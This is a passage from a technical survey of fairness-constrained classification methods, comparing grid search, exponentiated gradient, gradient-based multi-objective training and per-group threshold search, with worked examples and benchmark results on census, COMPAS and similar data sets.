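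Part of such a drop occurs because the mixture produces few distinct scores. Two classifiers mixed with weights 0.4 and 0.6 can give only the scores 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1. A single yes-or-no classifier that accepts 60% of positives and 10% of negatives has an AUC of (1 + 0.6 − 0.1)/2 = 0.75, even if it came from a model whose full scores rank people much better. Grid search avoids this because it returns one ordinary model that keeps its scores. But that model is trained on reweighted data, so a developer would need to check its scores before treating them as probabilities.

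### The first experiments

Agarwal and colleagues tested both methods in the paper that introduced them. They used four data sets and randomly split each into 75% for training and 25% for testing.

| Data set | Examples | Prediction | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census) | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Sex |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | Reoffending | Race (black or white) |
| Law school | 20,649 | Passing the bar exam | Race (black or white) |
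| Dutch census | 60,420 | Prestigious occupation | Sex |

The fifth data set was the four-group version of Adult, which combines sex and race. On each data set they enforced demographic parity and equalised odds separately, and they trained both logistic regression and gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. This gave 20 comparisons, and they ran grid search on the 16 with two groups.

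The baselines were an ordinary classifier and three earlier fairness methods. Post-processing, from Hardt and colleagues, adjusts the output of a trained classifier. The other two, both from Kamiran and Calders, are reweighting and relabelling, which changes the labels of training examples near the decision boundary and retrains the classifier. Relabelling works only with two groups, and the experiments used both methods only for demographic parity. In an appendix, Agarwal and colleagues made the strength of both methods adjustable, so that each could produce a range of trade-offs between accuracy and fairness instead of a single classifier.

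Post-processing requires each person's group at prediction time, so the experimenters included the protected attribute among the features for every method. This gave every method the same information, but it also made the task easier for the two new methods, whose results may be less favourable when a developer has to withhold the attribute.

Most methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, and on every data set the errors varied much less than the violations. The Dutch census data was the exception, with the largest relative increase in error. The baselines had different weaknesses:

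- Relabelling often produced classifiers that another method dominated.
- Reweighting produced classifiers on the frontier, but often with a substantial disparity left.
- Post-processing brought the disparity close enough to zero that the test data could not show any, but its error was sometimes higher than that of exponentiated gradient at a similar disparity.

Exponentiated gradient matched or beat all of them on the test data, within statistical uncertainty. This held for the four-group version too, the paper's only evidence on more than two groups.

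Grid search did slightly worse than exponentiated gradient on the training data, and on some data sets it did not reach disparities as low. This fits the theory, because a very small violation may be achievable only with a mixture of classifiers. On the test data, the two methods' results were very close.

The difference disappeared partly because the test plots show what Agarwal and colleagues call the convex envelope of each method's classifiers, which includes the straight lines between them. A point between two classifiers on such a line is a randomised mixture of them, so the plots for grid search include trade-offs that no single classifier from the grid achieves. An organisation that chose grid search to avoid randomisation could use only the classifiers at the corners of the curve.

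Sampling error also makes small differences hard to detect. The COMPAS test set has about 1,980 people. If the two groups were the same size and a classifier accepted 40% of each, the measured violation would have a standard error of about 0.011. The experiments used tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1, but a test set of this size is too small to distinguish a true violation of 0.001 from one of 0.01. Grid search's failure to reach the smallest training disparities therefore matters little in practice on data sets this small, though it could matter more with millions of records.

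### Later benchmarks

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, ran both methods on much larger datasets, with equalised odds as the constraint. Five prediction tasks came from the American Community Survey, a US census survey, and had 0.6 to 2.3 million rows each. A sixth used a medical survey with 49,075 rows. For each task, they trained 20 combinations of learner and fairness method, each with 50 random choices of the learner's settings. They ran the census tasks once with four racial groups and once with two, for a total of 11,000 models.

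With gradient-boosted trees, the two methods with the best frontiers were exponentiated gradient and FairGBM, which builds the fairness constraint into the boosting. Grid search's frontiers were not as good, but when predicting changes of address, it produced the most accurate model once Cruz and Hardt had removed the fairness adjustment. They suggest that fairness methods may sometimes gain accuracy simply because they use more computation than an ordinary model.

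Both methods took about 10 to 100 times as long to fit as the boosted trees alone. This is roughly in line with the number of training runs, since 50 iterations with one or two runs each multiply the work by 50 to 100. Both also needed more memory, and Cruz and Hardt allocated 64 GB to each job that used either method, compared with a minimum of 16 GB for the others. Across all methods, the median job time was 10.3 minutes and the mean was 112 minutes, because a few slow methods, including exponentiated gradient, raised the mean.

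The four-group census experiments took 10,528 CPU hours and the two-group ones took 9,967. These totals are weak evidence of how either method's running time grows with the number of groups, because they cover all 20 combinations and the two-group data had fewer rows. A fixed limit on iterations or grid points would also keep the time down, regardless of the quality of the result.

The problem did get harder with more groups. On the income task, the most accurate model's largest gap between groups was 0.16 with two groups and 0.38 with four. Cruz and Hardt's main finding was that adjusting the thresholds of one accurate model matched or beat every other model they trained, including those from grid search and exponentiated gradient.

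*FairlyUncertain* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2024) directly compares disparities under both methods on census income data, with one privileged and one unprivileged group. The equalised odds and selection-rate columns both show gaps between the groups.

| Method and constraint | Error | Selection-rate gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Exponentiated gradient, parity | 0.23 | 0.041 | 0.12 |
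| Grid search, parity | 0.23 | 0.083 | 0.14 |
| Exponentiated gradient, equalised odds | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.092 |
| Grid search, equalised odds | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Under demographic parity, grid search left about twice the selection-rate gap that exponentiated gradient did, at almost the same error. Its result also varied more, with a reported spread of 0.05 compared with 0.02. Under equalised odds, exponentiated gradient again had the better average, 0.092 compared with 0.13, but this difference is smaller than either method's spread (0.05 and 0.07).

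Rosenblatt and Witter also tried both methods on five regression tasks and found little difference between them. They measured the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions of predictions. On a data set about twins, both methods reduced this gap from 0.404 to about 0.357. On law school data, exponentiated gradient reduced it from 0.965 to 0.902 and grid search reduced it to 0.888. Neither method clearly reduced it on the other three data sets. The measure may not have suited the methods, since Fairlearn's regression constraint caps each group's average loss, not the gap between distributions.

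The most recent of these comparisons makes grid search look worse. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) trained classifiers on synthetic records that imitate real ones, with noise added to limit each person's influence on the result. They used AIF360's versions of both methods on Adult, COMPAS, income data from Utah and an artificial data set, each with two groups. They ran each experiment with 20 random seeds, 12 privacy levels and three learning algorithms, and tested the classifiers on real records.

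When trained on synthetic data, exponentiated gradient consistently reduced the disparities by a moderate amount, though by less than when trained on real data. Its accuracy stayed close to that of a classifier trained on the same synthetic data without a fairness method. Grid search helped on some data sets, including the artificial one, but its results were mostly hard to distinguish from those of training without a fairness method.

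The number of dimensions cannot be the explanation, because there are only two groups. Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested whether the default settings were the cause by trying 25 combinations of settings for each method on COMPAS. For grid search, they varied the number of points from 10 to 50 and the limit on the multipliers from 1 to 3. For exponentiated gradient, they raised the iteration limit from 50 to as much as 150 and changed the precision at which it stops. The trade-offs changed only slightly.

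The benchmark did not vary the weight that grid search gives to fairness when choosing its final classifier. The default rule weighs error and fairness violation equally on the training data, so it may pass over a fairer classifier in the grid, particularly when the training records are synthetic. A better test would evaluate every classifier in the grid on separate data and compare the whole frontier, as Agarwal and colleagues did. The benchmark does show what a developer can expect from using the one model that the library's grid search returns.

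## Gradient methods that train the model and the trade-off together

Grid search and exponentiated gradient train each model to completion before measuring its fairness. This is fast with logistic regression, but if a neural network takes a day to train, exponentiated gradient could need 50 to 100 days for a single tolerance. Neural networks learn in thousands of gradient steps, each on a small random batch of cases. A developer can measure unfairness and adjust the balance between error and fairness during those steps. One training run then yields one, or sometimes many, points on the frontier.

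### Descent on the model, ascent on the multipliers

Write θ for the model's parameters. The simplest method repeats two updates:

θ ← θ − η₁ × gradient of [loss(θ) + Σ_k λ_k γ̃_k(θ)]

λ_k ← max(0, λ_k + η₂ (γ̃_k(θ) − ε)).

Here loss(θ) is a smooth measure of error, γ̃_k is a smooth substitute for the violation of constraint k, and η₁ and η₂ are step sizes. Each step adjusts the model to lower the Lagrangian and the multipliers to raise it. If a violation is 0.20, the tolerance is 0.01 and η₂ is 0.05, one step adds 0.0095 to the multiplier. Fifty such steps would raise it from zero to about 0.48 if the violation stayed the same, but the violation changes as the model trains. Exponentiated gradient works similarly, but replaces the model update in the first line with a full training run.

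The expression in brackets is a single number, so each step needs only one gradient, however many constraints there are. Under demographic parity, an extra group adds two multipliers and a little arithmetic. A bigger problem is that random batches can miss small groups. If a group makes up 1% of the data, a random batch of 100 cases has a 37% chance of containing none of its members. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) draw the same number of cases from every group to estimate the constraints, so the number of cases per step grows in proportion to the number of groups.

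The two updates can also oscillate. If one player picks x to minimise x·y and the other picks y to maximise it, the solution is x = y = 0, but simultaneous gradient steps of size η multiply the squared distance from it by 1 + η² each time, so the players spiral outwards. In fair training, the model overshoots parity, the multipliers reverse, and the model swings back. Exponentiated gradient deals with this by averaging classifiers, which guarantees convergence. Averaging a neural network's parameters does not guarantee it.

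An augmented Lagrangian adds the penalty (ρ/2) × violation², which pushes the model back toward satisfying the constraint before the multiplier has adjusted. In the toy problem, adding ρx²/2 turns the outward spiral into an inward one if the steps are small.

### Smooth substitutes and the proxy-Lagrangian

Because a selection rate changes only when a prediction flips, its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the model no direction to move in. Common substitutes are a group's average loss, the covariance between group membership and the model's score, and a soft count of acceptances. Mondal and colleagues use the soft count

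tanh(5(score − cut-off))/2 + 0.5,

which is close to 0 for low scores and close to 1 for high ones.

The soft selection rate can be badly wrong when scores are close to the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5, everyone in group a scores 0.51 and everyone in group b scores 0.49. The classifier accepts all of group a and none of group b, but the soft selection rates are 52.5% and 47.5%. A developer who allows a gap of 5 percentage points would see nothing to correct, even though the actual gap is 100 points.

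In a COMPAS example from *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning*, the most accurate classifier wrongly predicted reoffending for 35% of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 17.5% of the white ones. With the covariance at zero, the rates still differed, at 28% and 23%. The paper suggests that the sample was too small for a good approximation. Another likely reason is that this covariance depends on how far the misclassified people fall on the wrong side of the cut-off, while the error rate depends only on how many there are.

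Cotter and colleagues' 2019 proxy-Lagrangian method uses the substitute γ̃_k only to update the model, which requires a gradient. It updates the multipliers with the true violation γ_k, since that step requires only the violation's size. In the example with scores of 0.51 and 0.49, the multipliers would keep rising until the actual selection rates converged.

The drawback is that one player's gain no longer exactly equals the other's loss, so the equilibrium argument behind exponentiated gradient does not carry over directly. Cotter and colleagues' guarantee is for a randomised mixture of models saved during training, so the objections to random decisions about people apply again.

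### Constraints or hand-tuned penalties

Many developers skip the multiplier updates, choose λ themselves and minimise loss + λ × unfairness. Each run is equivalent to one point of a grid search, and finding a good λ usually means training several models. According to Kliachkin and colleagues, Cotter and colleagues argue for constraints because the right penalty weight depends on the data set, whereas a practitioner can state a limit for each goal directly. Ramirez and colleagues argued for constraints at greater length in 2025.

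A manager or a court can understand a requirement that selection rates differ by at most five percentage points, but not a weight of 0.4 on unfairness.

Stating a limit does not ensure that a neural network will meet it, however. The network's loss is not convex, so training can settle at a point where no small step helps, although a better model exists elsewhere. Kliachkin and colleagues conclude that no current algorithm has guarantees for the general problem. Such an algorithm would have to cope with random estimates of both the loss and the constraints, with inequalities, and with functions that are neither convex nor smooth. Only three of the algorithms they reviewed accept random estimates of inequality constraints, and each falls short somewhere:

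- Stochastic Ghost solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find a direction. Its theory needs smooth functions, and the usual ReLU networks have kinks.
- SSL-ALM is an augmented Lagrangian method that also pulls the model towards a slowly moving copy of itself. Its original theory covers only linear constraints.
- The switching subgradient method reduces the loss when the estimated violation is small enough and reduces the violation otherwise. It allows kinks, but only in functions that become convex after adding a large enough quadratic term.

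### The 2025 benchmark

Kliachkin and colleagues tested these algorithms on US census survey data, predicting whether a person's income was above $50,000. They required the groups' average losses to be nearly equal. The first experiment used a network with two hidden layers and data on 17,917 people from Oklahoma, divided into white and non-white groups. The comparison included SSL-ALM without its smoothing term (plain ALM), ordinary training, and training with a fixed fairness penalty from the Fairret library. They ran each method ten times.

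The table shows average test results. The benchmark reports how far the groups' rates lie from their mean. With two groups, that distance is half the gap between them, so the gaps in the table are twice the benchmark's figures. The last column averages the gaps for the two true labels.

| Method | Error | Selection-rate gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20.9% | 0.196 | 0.310 |
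| Fixed penalty | 21.1% | 0.182 | 0.282 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 23.9% | 0.172 | 0.246 |
| Plain ALM | 24.4% | 0.116 | 0.228 |
| SSL-ALM | 22.3% | 0.166 | 0.216 |
| Switching subgradient | 21.2% | 0.206 | 0.336 |

Plain ALM reduced the selection-rate gap most, but its error rose by 3.5 percentage points. SSL-ALM had the smallest equalised odds gap, and its error rose by 1.4 points. Kliachkin and colleagues consider these two the best compromises. All the remaining gaps are large compared with those from exponentiated gradient on similar data.

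The switching subgradient method satisfied the training constraint better than any other method, but its gaps in both rates were slightly larger than those of ordinary training. Equal average losses do not imply equal selection rates, so a developer who cares about selection rates should constrain a quantity more closely related to them.

The second experiment used data from Virginia and five groups defined by marital status. Ordinary training broke the limit for widowed, divorced and never-married people. A fixed penalty with λ = 0.4 met every limit on the training data but eventually broke the limit for divorced people on the test data. The three constrained algorithms kept the violations within bounds while reducing the loss, and overall they performed comparably to the fixed penalty.

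The methods differed mainly in tuning. The penalty's results depended heavily on λ, and finding a good value took many preliminary runs. The experimenters also had to tune the constrained algorithms' settings, but these affected the results less, especially for SSL-ALM. The software can define up to 5.7 billion groups, but experiments with two and five groups give little evidence of how these algorithms behave with hundreds.

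### Lowering every objective at once

Multiple-gradient descent has no multipliers for the developer to set. It treats error and unfairness as separate objectives and looks for a step that reduces both. Let g₁ and g₂ be their gradients. The method takes the weighted average

d = αg₁ + (1 − α)g₂, with α between 0 and 1,

that has the smallest length, and moves the model in the direction −d. For two objectives, the best weight is

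α = g₂·(g₂ − g₁) / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²,

cut off at 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the gradient of the error is (2, 0) and the gradient of the unfairness is (−1, 1). Then α = 4/10 and d = (0.2, 0.6). To a first approximation, a step of size 0.1 along −d lowers both objectives by 0.04. The same step against the error gradient alone would lower the error by 0.4 but raise the unfairness by 0.2.

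The shortest average, d, works because its dot product with every objective's gradient is at least ‖d‖². If some gradient had a smaller dot product, shifting a little weight towards it would make d shorter. When d is zero, no small step improves every objective, and the method stops at what is called a Pareto stationary point. If the objectives are not convex, this point may be some distance from the true frontier.

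At every step, the method computes a gradient for each objective, then takes the dot product of every pair of gradients to find the weights. With m objectives, that makes m gradients and m(m + 1)/2 dot products, including each gradient's product with itself.

The method can also stop at a useless model. If a linear model's feature weights are all zero, everyone gets the same score, so the squared covariance between score and group is zero, and so is its gradient. Putting all the weight on the fairness objective then gives d = 0, and training ends with a model that ignores the features. Random starting points make it unlikely that training will reach exactly such a point, but steps also shrink near it.

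### Spreading points along the frontier

One run of multiple-gradient descent leads to one point, and the developer has little say in which. *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning* builds a whole frontier by running many copies and discarding the poor ones:

1. Start with five random models.
2. Add slightly altered copies of each.
3. From every model, take a few steps on random batches, repeat this several times, and keep each result.
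4. Remove the dominated models, thin out crowded stretches of the frontier, and return to step 2.

The process ends when the list holds more than 1,500 models or when one line of descent has taken more than 1,000 steps. The models spread out because the random alterations and random batches push copies of the same model towards different trade-offs. The paper reports no known convergence result for a whole frontier under reasonable assumptions.

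On the Adult census data, with sex as the protected attribute, the frontier reached almost no disparity within about 1.5 percentage points of the highest accuracy. The paper also compared the multi-gradient method with a constrained solver that minimised the loss at evenly spaced tolerances, on 20 artificial data sets and 20 samples of Adult. The solver's points were slightly closer to the best known frontier, but the multi-gradient method covered the frontier more evenly and needed less computing time per point. Time per point favours a method that produces many similar models, so the more even coverage is the more useful advantage.

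For race, which has five values in Adult, the paper used the largest squared covariance of any group as a single fairness objective, with a smooth approximation of the maximum, instead of adding an objective for each group. This keeps the number of objectives at two for any number of groups, but it shows only the curve of error against the worst case.

This version gives small groups very little weight. The covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the group's average score and everyone else's, where p is the group's share of the data. White people make up 86% of the records and the group labelled "Other" makes up 0.8%. For the same difference in average score, the squared covariance is about 240 times as large for the white group as for "Other". Dividing each covariance by p(1 − p) would correct this but would make the small groups' estimates noisy.

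Another experiment in the paper used the method with three objectives: error, disparity by sex and disparity by race. On the Adult dataset, reducing one disparity did not require increasing the other.

### Reaching the points that weighted sums miss

Multiple-gradient descent can stop on stretches of the frontier that no weighted sum reaches, but only by chance. Chebyshev scalarisation aims at them. It minimises

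max{ w₁ × (error − lowest possible error), w₂ × (violation − lowest possible violation) },

so only the larger of the two weighted shortfalls counts.

Recall the three classifiers A, B and C from the comparison of grid search with exponentiated gradient. Their errors were 0.15, 0.18 and 0.20 and their violations 0.20, 0.12 and 0, and no multiplier ever selected B. The lowest possible values are 0.15 and 0. With w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 1:

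| Classifier | Weighted error shortfall | Weighted violation | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

The weights select B as long as w₁ is between 2.4 and 6.7 times w₂. In principle, every point on the frontier has a pair of weights that selects it.

The method can also return a point that is not on the frontier. A classifier with B's error and a violation of only 0.05 would dominate B, but the larger of its two shortfalls would still be 0.12, so the formula would give both the same value. A developer should still remove dominated models at the end.

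Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, trained neural networks this way on Adult and on data about reoffending. They first rescaled both objectives to run from 0 to 1, which they found crucial. They trained one network for each of 15 weights on each of 100 random splits of the data, or 1,500 networks per data set. Each network takes about 30 minutes to train, so one frontier takes 7.5 hours on one machine. The method is still a grid search over weights, with one complete training run per point, but it uses a better formula to combine the objectives.

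For comparison, they trained another 1,500 networks by an adversarial method, in which a second network is trained to predict the protected attribute from the first network's prediction. On Adult with sex as the attribute, 44 of the Chebyshev networks were undominated, against 13 of the adversarial ones. In the other two comparisons, the counts were 33 against 9 and 89 against 27, in the same order. These counts are a rough measure, since a method with a single outstanding network would score 1. Pooling 100 test sets also favours networks that happened to get an easy split.

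In practice, many different weights produced nearly the same network, and some networks were dominated. Wei and Niethammer attribute the dominated networks mainly to imperfect training. They had spaced the weights roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale to avoid clumps of similar models.

A Chebyshev step takes about as much compute as a step on a weighted sum. One axis of weights is enough for any number of groups if the second objective is the worst violation over all groups, but if each group's violation is a separate objective, the grid has an axis for each group and its size again grows exponentially with the number of groups.

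### A two-level method and its case against grids

Kamani, Forsati and colleagues (2021), in *Pareto Efficient Fairness in Supervised Learning*, object to grids of fixed weights because of the same problems that affect grid search: the grid grows exponentially, its solutions are unevenly spaced, and no weights reach some parts of the frontier.

An alternative method solves two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the shortest weighted average of the gradients, and the outer problem is to take one step along it. This is multiple-gradient descent with two changes. The method scales every gradient to the same length, so a small fairness gradient cannot stop training on its own. It also solves the inner problem only approximately, with a few gradient steps on the weights.

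Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so each pair of groups has a fairness objective based on the difference between their losses on positive cases. With K groups, this gives 1 + K(K − 1)/2 objectives, including the one for accuracy. The table compares this number with the number of multipliers in descent-ascent. Descent-ascent needs one gradient per step in every row.

| Groups | Multipliers, descent-ascent | Objectives, one per pair | Dot products per step |
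|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 11 | 66 |
| 8 | 16 | 29 | 435 |
| 36 | 72 | 631 | 199,396 |

Quadratic growth is far slower than a grid's exponential growth, and much of it is avoidable because the gradient for a pair of groups is a multiple of the difference between the two groups' gradients. With 36 groups, a program could compute 37 gradients, one for the overall loss and one for each group, and then get all 630 pairwise gradients by subtraction.

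Because of the same overlap, the proven convergence rate does not apply here. The proof assumes that the inner problem is strongly convex, so that only one set of weights is best. It bases this assumption on there being fewer objectives than parameters. But the ten pairwise gradients for five groups come from only four independent differences, so many sets of weights give the same average. The step is still well defined, so the method may work just as well.

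Kamani and colleagues compared the method with ordinary training, with grid searches of 100 classifiers each, and with FERM, which minimises error under a linear approximation of the fairness constraint. All the methods used linear classifiers called support vector machines. The gap is the difference in true positive rates.

| Method | Adult, sex: accuracy | Gap | COMPAS, sex: accuracy | Gap | COMPAS, race: accuracy | Gap |
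|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 0.262 | 60.4% | 0.264 | 60.4% | 0.264 |
| FERM | 79.4% | 0.017 | 51.3% | 0.093 | 58.6% | 0.088 |
| Grid search | 77.5% | 0.034 | 58.1% | 0.038 | 58.3% | 0.026 |
| Two-level | 79.7% | 0.002 | 58.7% | 0.035 | 60.3% | 0.008 |

The two-level method has the best average on every measure among the three fairness methods. Its advantage over grid search is clear on Adult but tiny on COMPAS with sex, where the two methods' gaps of 0.035 and 0.038 each have a spread of more than 0.02. Ordinary training has exactly the same gap for sex and race on COMPAS, which looks like a copying error.

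The comparison also puts grid search at a disadvantage. Its figures are averages over several undominated classifiers, whereas a developer would pick one. All three problems have two groups and one constraint per true label considered, so the grid is a line and 100 points are ample. A shortage of points cannot explain why grid search reached only 77.5% accuracy on Adult, where always predicting a low income is right about 75% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues found much smaller losses in accuracy on the same data, which suggests that the set-up of the baseline contributed to the low accuracy.

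The developer can also steer the method towards a chosen compromise by giving each objective a preference π_i. The method looks for a frontier point where π_i h_i is equal for all objectives, with h_i as the value of objective i. It adds an objective that measures how far the model is from this balance, and after reaching the frontier it moves the model along it towards the target. Keeping the models found on the way gives many points per run. On Adult, ten runs yielded more than 15,000 undominated models. Nearly all the undominated classifiers from a grid of 200 were worse than some model on this frontier, on test data as well, though having thousands of candidates instead of 200 is itself an advantage.

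With the five racial groups in Adult, the method handled 11 objectives. It raised the groups' true positive rates and brought them close together, with accuracy near that of ordinary training and slightly more false positives. Kamani and colleagues compared it only with ordinary training because they considered a grid search to require too much computation. A grid over four free multipliers, with 10 values each, would have taken 10,000 training runs. The experiment shows that the two-level method can run with five groups, but not that it finds better models than exponentiated gradient would.

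### Intersecting groups

APFEx, the method of Mondal and colleagues, treats every combination of protected attributes as a group. It switches between three ways of choosing the weights on the gradients:

- When the objectives' gradients point in similar directions, it uses the shortest average, as in multiple-gradient descent.
- When some objectives improve faster than others, it gives more weight to the slow ones. An objective whose loss fell by a fraction r in the last step gets a weight proportional to exp(−τr). With τ = 10, an objective that improved by 10% gets a weight of 0.31 and one that improved by 2% gets 0.69.
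- When progress stalls for several steps, it draws the weights at random.

The method divides each gradient by an estimate of its loss's maximum value before combining them, so that a loss with large values does not dominate the combined gradient.

The fairness loss is the average absolute difference in rates over all pairs of groups. Three attributes with two values each make 8 groups and 28 pairs. The number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of groups, but each pair adds only a subtraction because the rates are computed once per group. The matrix of dot products has one row per objective. Mondal and colleagues count one objective for prediction and one for each attribute, so three attributes give a 4 × 4 matrix. Each step therefore requires only modest computation, even with many combined groups.

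Averaging over pairs understates the gap when only one group is treated differently. If seven of eight groups have the same selection rate and the eighth's is 0.28 lower, only 7 of the 28 pairwise differences are nonzero, and the average is 0.07. In general, with K groups, the average is 2/K of that one group's gap, so its treatment affects the loss less as K grows. Penalizing the worst violation avoids this problem because the worst violation equals the full gap for any K.

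Mondal and colleagues prove that the method approaches a Pareto stationary point at a rate of 1/√T after T steps, so getting ten times closer takes a hundred times as many steps. The proof requires smooth objectives, but the absolute difference between two groups' rates is not smooth where the rates are equal, which is where fair models lie.

### Searching over group weights

Fairness penalties and constraints can make a model worse for one group without helping any other. *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) introduces BADR, a two-level method that rules this out. The lower level trains a model on a weighted sum of the groups' losses, and the upper level adjusts the weights to minimise the developer's chosen fairness measure. BADR's frontier consists of models for which no group's loss can fall unless another's rises, and is not the curve of error against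 fairness violation.

BADR uses gradients to adjust the group weights instead of searching a grid, which would have K − 1 dimensions for K groups. At each step it updates the model, the weights and an auxiliary vector v, which estimates the direction in which the model's parameters should move to reduce unfairness. If a group's loss falls in that direction, the group's weight rises. Each step needs information about the curvature of the weighted loss and one gradient per group, so the gradient computation grows linearly with K.

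Tanji and colleagues measured running time with up to 36 groups, each a combination of age, race and sex. They used a slower variant that fully retrains the model for each set of weights. With its default solver, the average time stayed nearly constant beyond 10 groups. The variant ran out of memory at 25,000 records on a laptop with 32 GB, so they recommend the step-by-step version for large data sets.

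The guarantees require strongly convex losses, such as logistic regression with a standard penalty on large coefficients, so they do not cover neural networks. A model flexible enough to fit every group as well as a separate model for each would minimise all the groups' losses at once, whatever the weights. The frontier would then be a single point, and no choice of weights could narrow a gap in selection rates. The weights used in grid search avoid this because they depend on the true label as well as the group, so they can raise or lower the loss assigned to accepting someone. BADR is therefore better suited to developers who want to avoid needless harm to any group than to those who must meet a particular parity target.

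### One network for every trade-off

A single network can also learn the whole range of trade-offs if it takes the trade-off as an input. For each batch, the training program draws a multiplier λ at random, passes it to the network along with the features, and minimizes loss + λ × unfairness. Changing λ then changes the predictions without retraining. Taufiq and colleagues used this approach in 2024 to estimate the accuracy-fairness curve from one training run, with confidence intervals to account for the limited data. A related design from 2021 uses a second network, called a hypernetwork, which takes the preferred trade-off and outputs the classifier's parameters.

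With one multiplier on the worst violation, the number of groups hardly affects the amount of computation. A developer who wants to weight each group separately needs one network input per free multiplier, or seven for eight groups under demographic parity. There is still only one training run, but the multiplier settings sampled during training become as sparse as in random search, so the network has to infer most combinations from distant examples. That works if the best classifier changes gradually with the multipliers. Where it jumps, as from A to C at a multiplier of 0.25, the network is likely to blend the two classifiers, so the developer should measure error and violations on separate data at the exact setting intended for use.

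## Searching over decision thresholds without retraining

Every point on a multiplier grid requires a training run. A developer can instead train one model that gives each person a score, usually an estimated probability of a positive label, and then choose a separate decision threshold for each group. Testing a new set of thresholds requires only some counting, so a full search is practical for a few groups, even though the number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of groups.

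### Why group thresholds can be optimal

When a classifier takes each person's group as an input and estimates probabilities correctly, changing the multipliers in a grid search changes only its decision thresholds. It accepts people in group a whose probability exceeds (1 + δ_a)/2, where δ_a is the group's cost adjustment. In the earlier 80/20 example, adjustments of 0.1 and −0.4 gave thresholds of 55% and 30%, which the developer could have set directly without retraining.

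Under demographic parity, no other kind of rule is more accurate than setting a threshold for each group. Suppose a bank accepts an applicant with a 40% chance of repaying and rejects another from the same group with a 60% chance. Each decision has a 60% chance of being wrong. Swapping the two decisions lowers both chances to 40% and leaves the group's selection rate unchanged. The bank can keep swapping within each group until it accepts exactly the people above some threshold. A similar argument works for equal true positive rates and for equal false positive rates.

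The argument assumes that the probabilities are correct, that the rule may use the group, and that a threshold can select any share of a group. It also depends on the fairness measure. One threshold per group may not be enough for equalised odds. Wilms and Heitz show that for measures such as positive predictive value (the share of accepted people who turn out positive), the best rule may accept only people below a cut-off. A bank could lower a group's positive predictive value by rejecting the group's safest applicants, a practice known as cherry-picking. A search limited to rules that accept everyone above a threshold would miss these solutions.

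### How OxonFair searches

*OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) is an open-source toolkit that searches a grid of group thresholds. For each group, it sorts people from the highest score to the lowest and keeps a running count of positive and negative labels. At any threshold, the positive count gives the true positives and the negative count gives the false positives. Subtracting these counts from the group's total positives and negatives gives the false negatives and true negatives.

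In an example with two groups of five people each, the labels in order of score are 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 in group a and 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 in group b.

| People accepted | a: true positives | a: false positives | a: errors | b: true positives | b: false positives | b: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
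| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Each group has six possible thresholds, so there are 36 combinations. Evaluating a combination requires only one row from each half of the table. Accepting two people from group a and one from group b produces two errors and a gap of 20 percentage points. Closing the gap adds at least one error.

A naive search over T thresholds for each of k groups goes through all n people for every combination of thresholds, which takes on the order of n·T^k steps. OxonFair goes through the people only once, to sort and count them, and then combines the counts, which takes on the order of T^k + n log n steps. For 34,000 people, 50 thresholds and four groups, this reduces about 200 billion steps to about 7 million. The toolkit searches a coarse grid first, then a finer one over the most promising range. It keeps the combinations on the frontier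 and returns the thresholds that best meet the developer's objective within the constraint.

The T^k term remains because the toolkit still tries every combination. Delaney and colleagues accept this so that a developer can optimise any measure that depends on the four counts, such as the F1 score, or require that the classifier finds at least 90% of the positive cases in every group. They argue that any threshold method covering a wide enough set of objectives will be exponential in the number of groups.

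Some measures, such as demographic parity with ordinary error, do not need the exponential search. If the groups' selection rates may differ by at most five percentage points, they all lie in some band five points wide. For each band, a developer can find the best threshold for each group separately and add up the errors. The developer only needs to try bands that start at a selection rate some group can reach. With four groups and 100 thresholds each, that means at most 400 bands and 400 thresholds to check in each, or 160,000 checks instead of 100 million combinations.

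### Timings on the Adult data

Delaney and colleagues compared OxonFair with Fairlearn's implementation of Agarwal and colleagues' reductions methods on the Adult census data. They enforced demographic parity by race on 70% of the records, using an M2 MacBook. They started with five racial groups and repeatedly merged the smallest into "Other" to get four, three and two.

| Groups | Time, Fairlearn | Search time, OxonFair | Accuracy, Fairlearn | Accuracy, OxonFair | Disparity, Fairlearn | Disparity, OxonFair |
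|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.0 s | 0.04 s | 86.9% | 86.9% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 25.0 s | 0.07 s | 86.5% | 86.8% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 28.4 s | 0.79 s | 86.7% | 86.8% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 47.0 s | 42.9 s | 86.5% | 86.9% | 3.8% | 1.9% |

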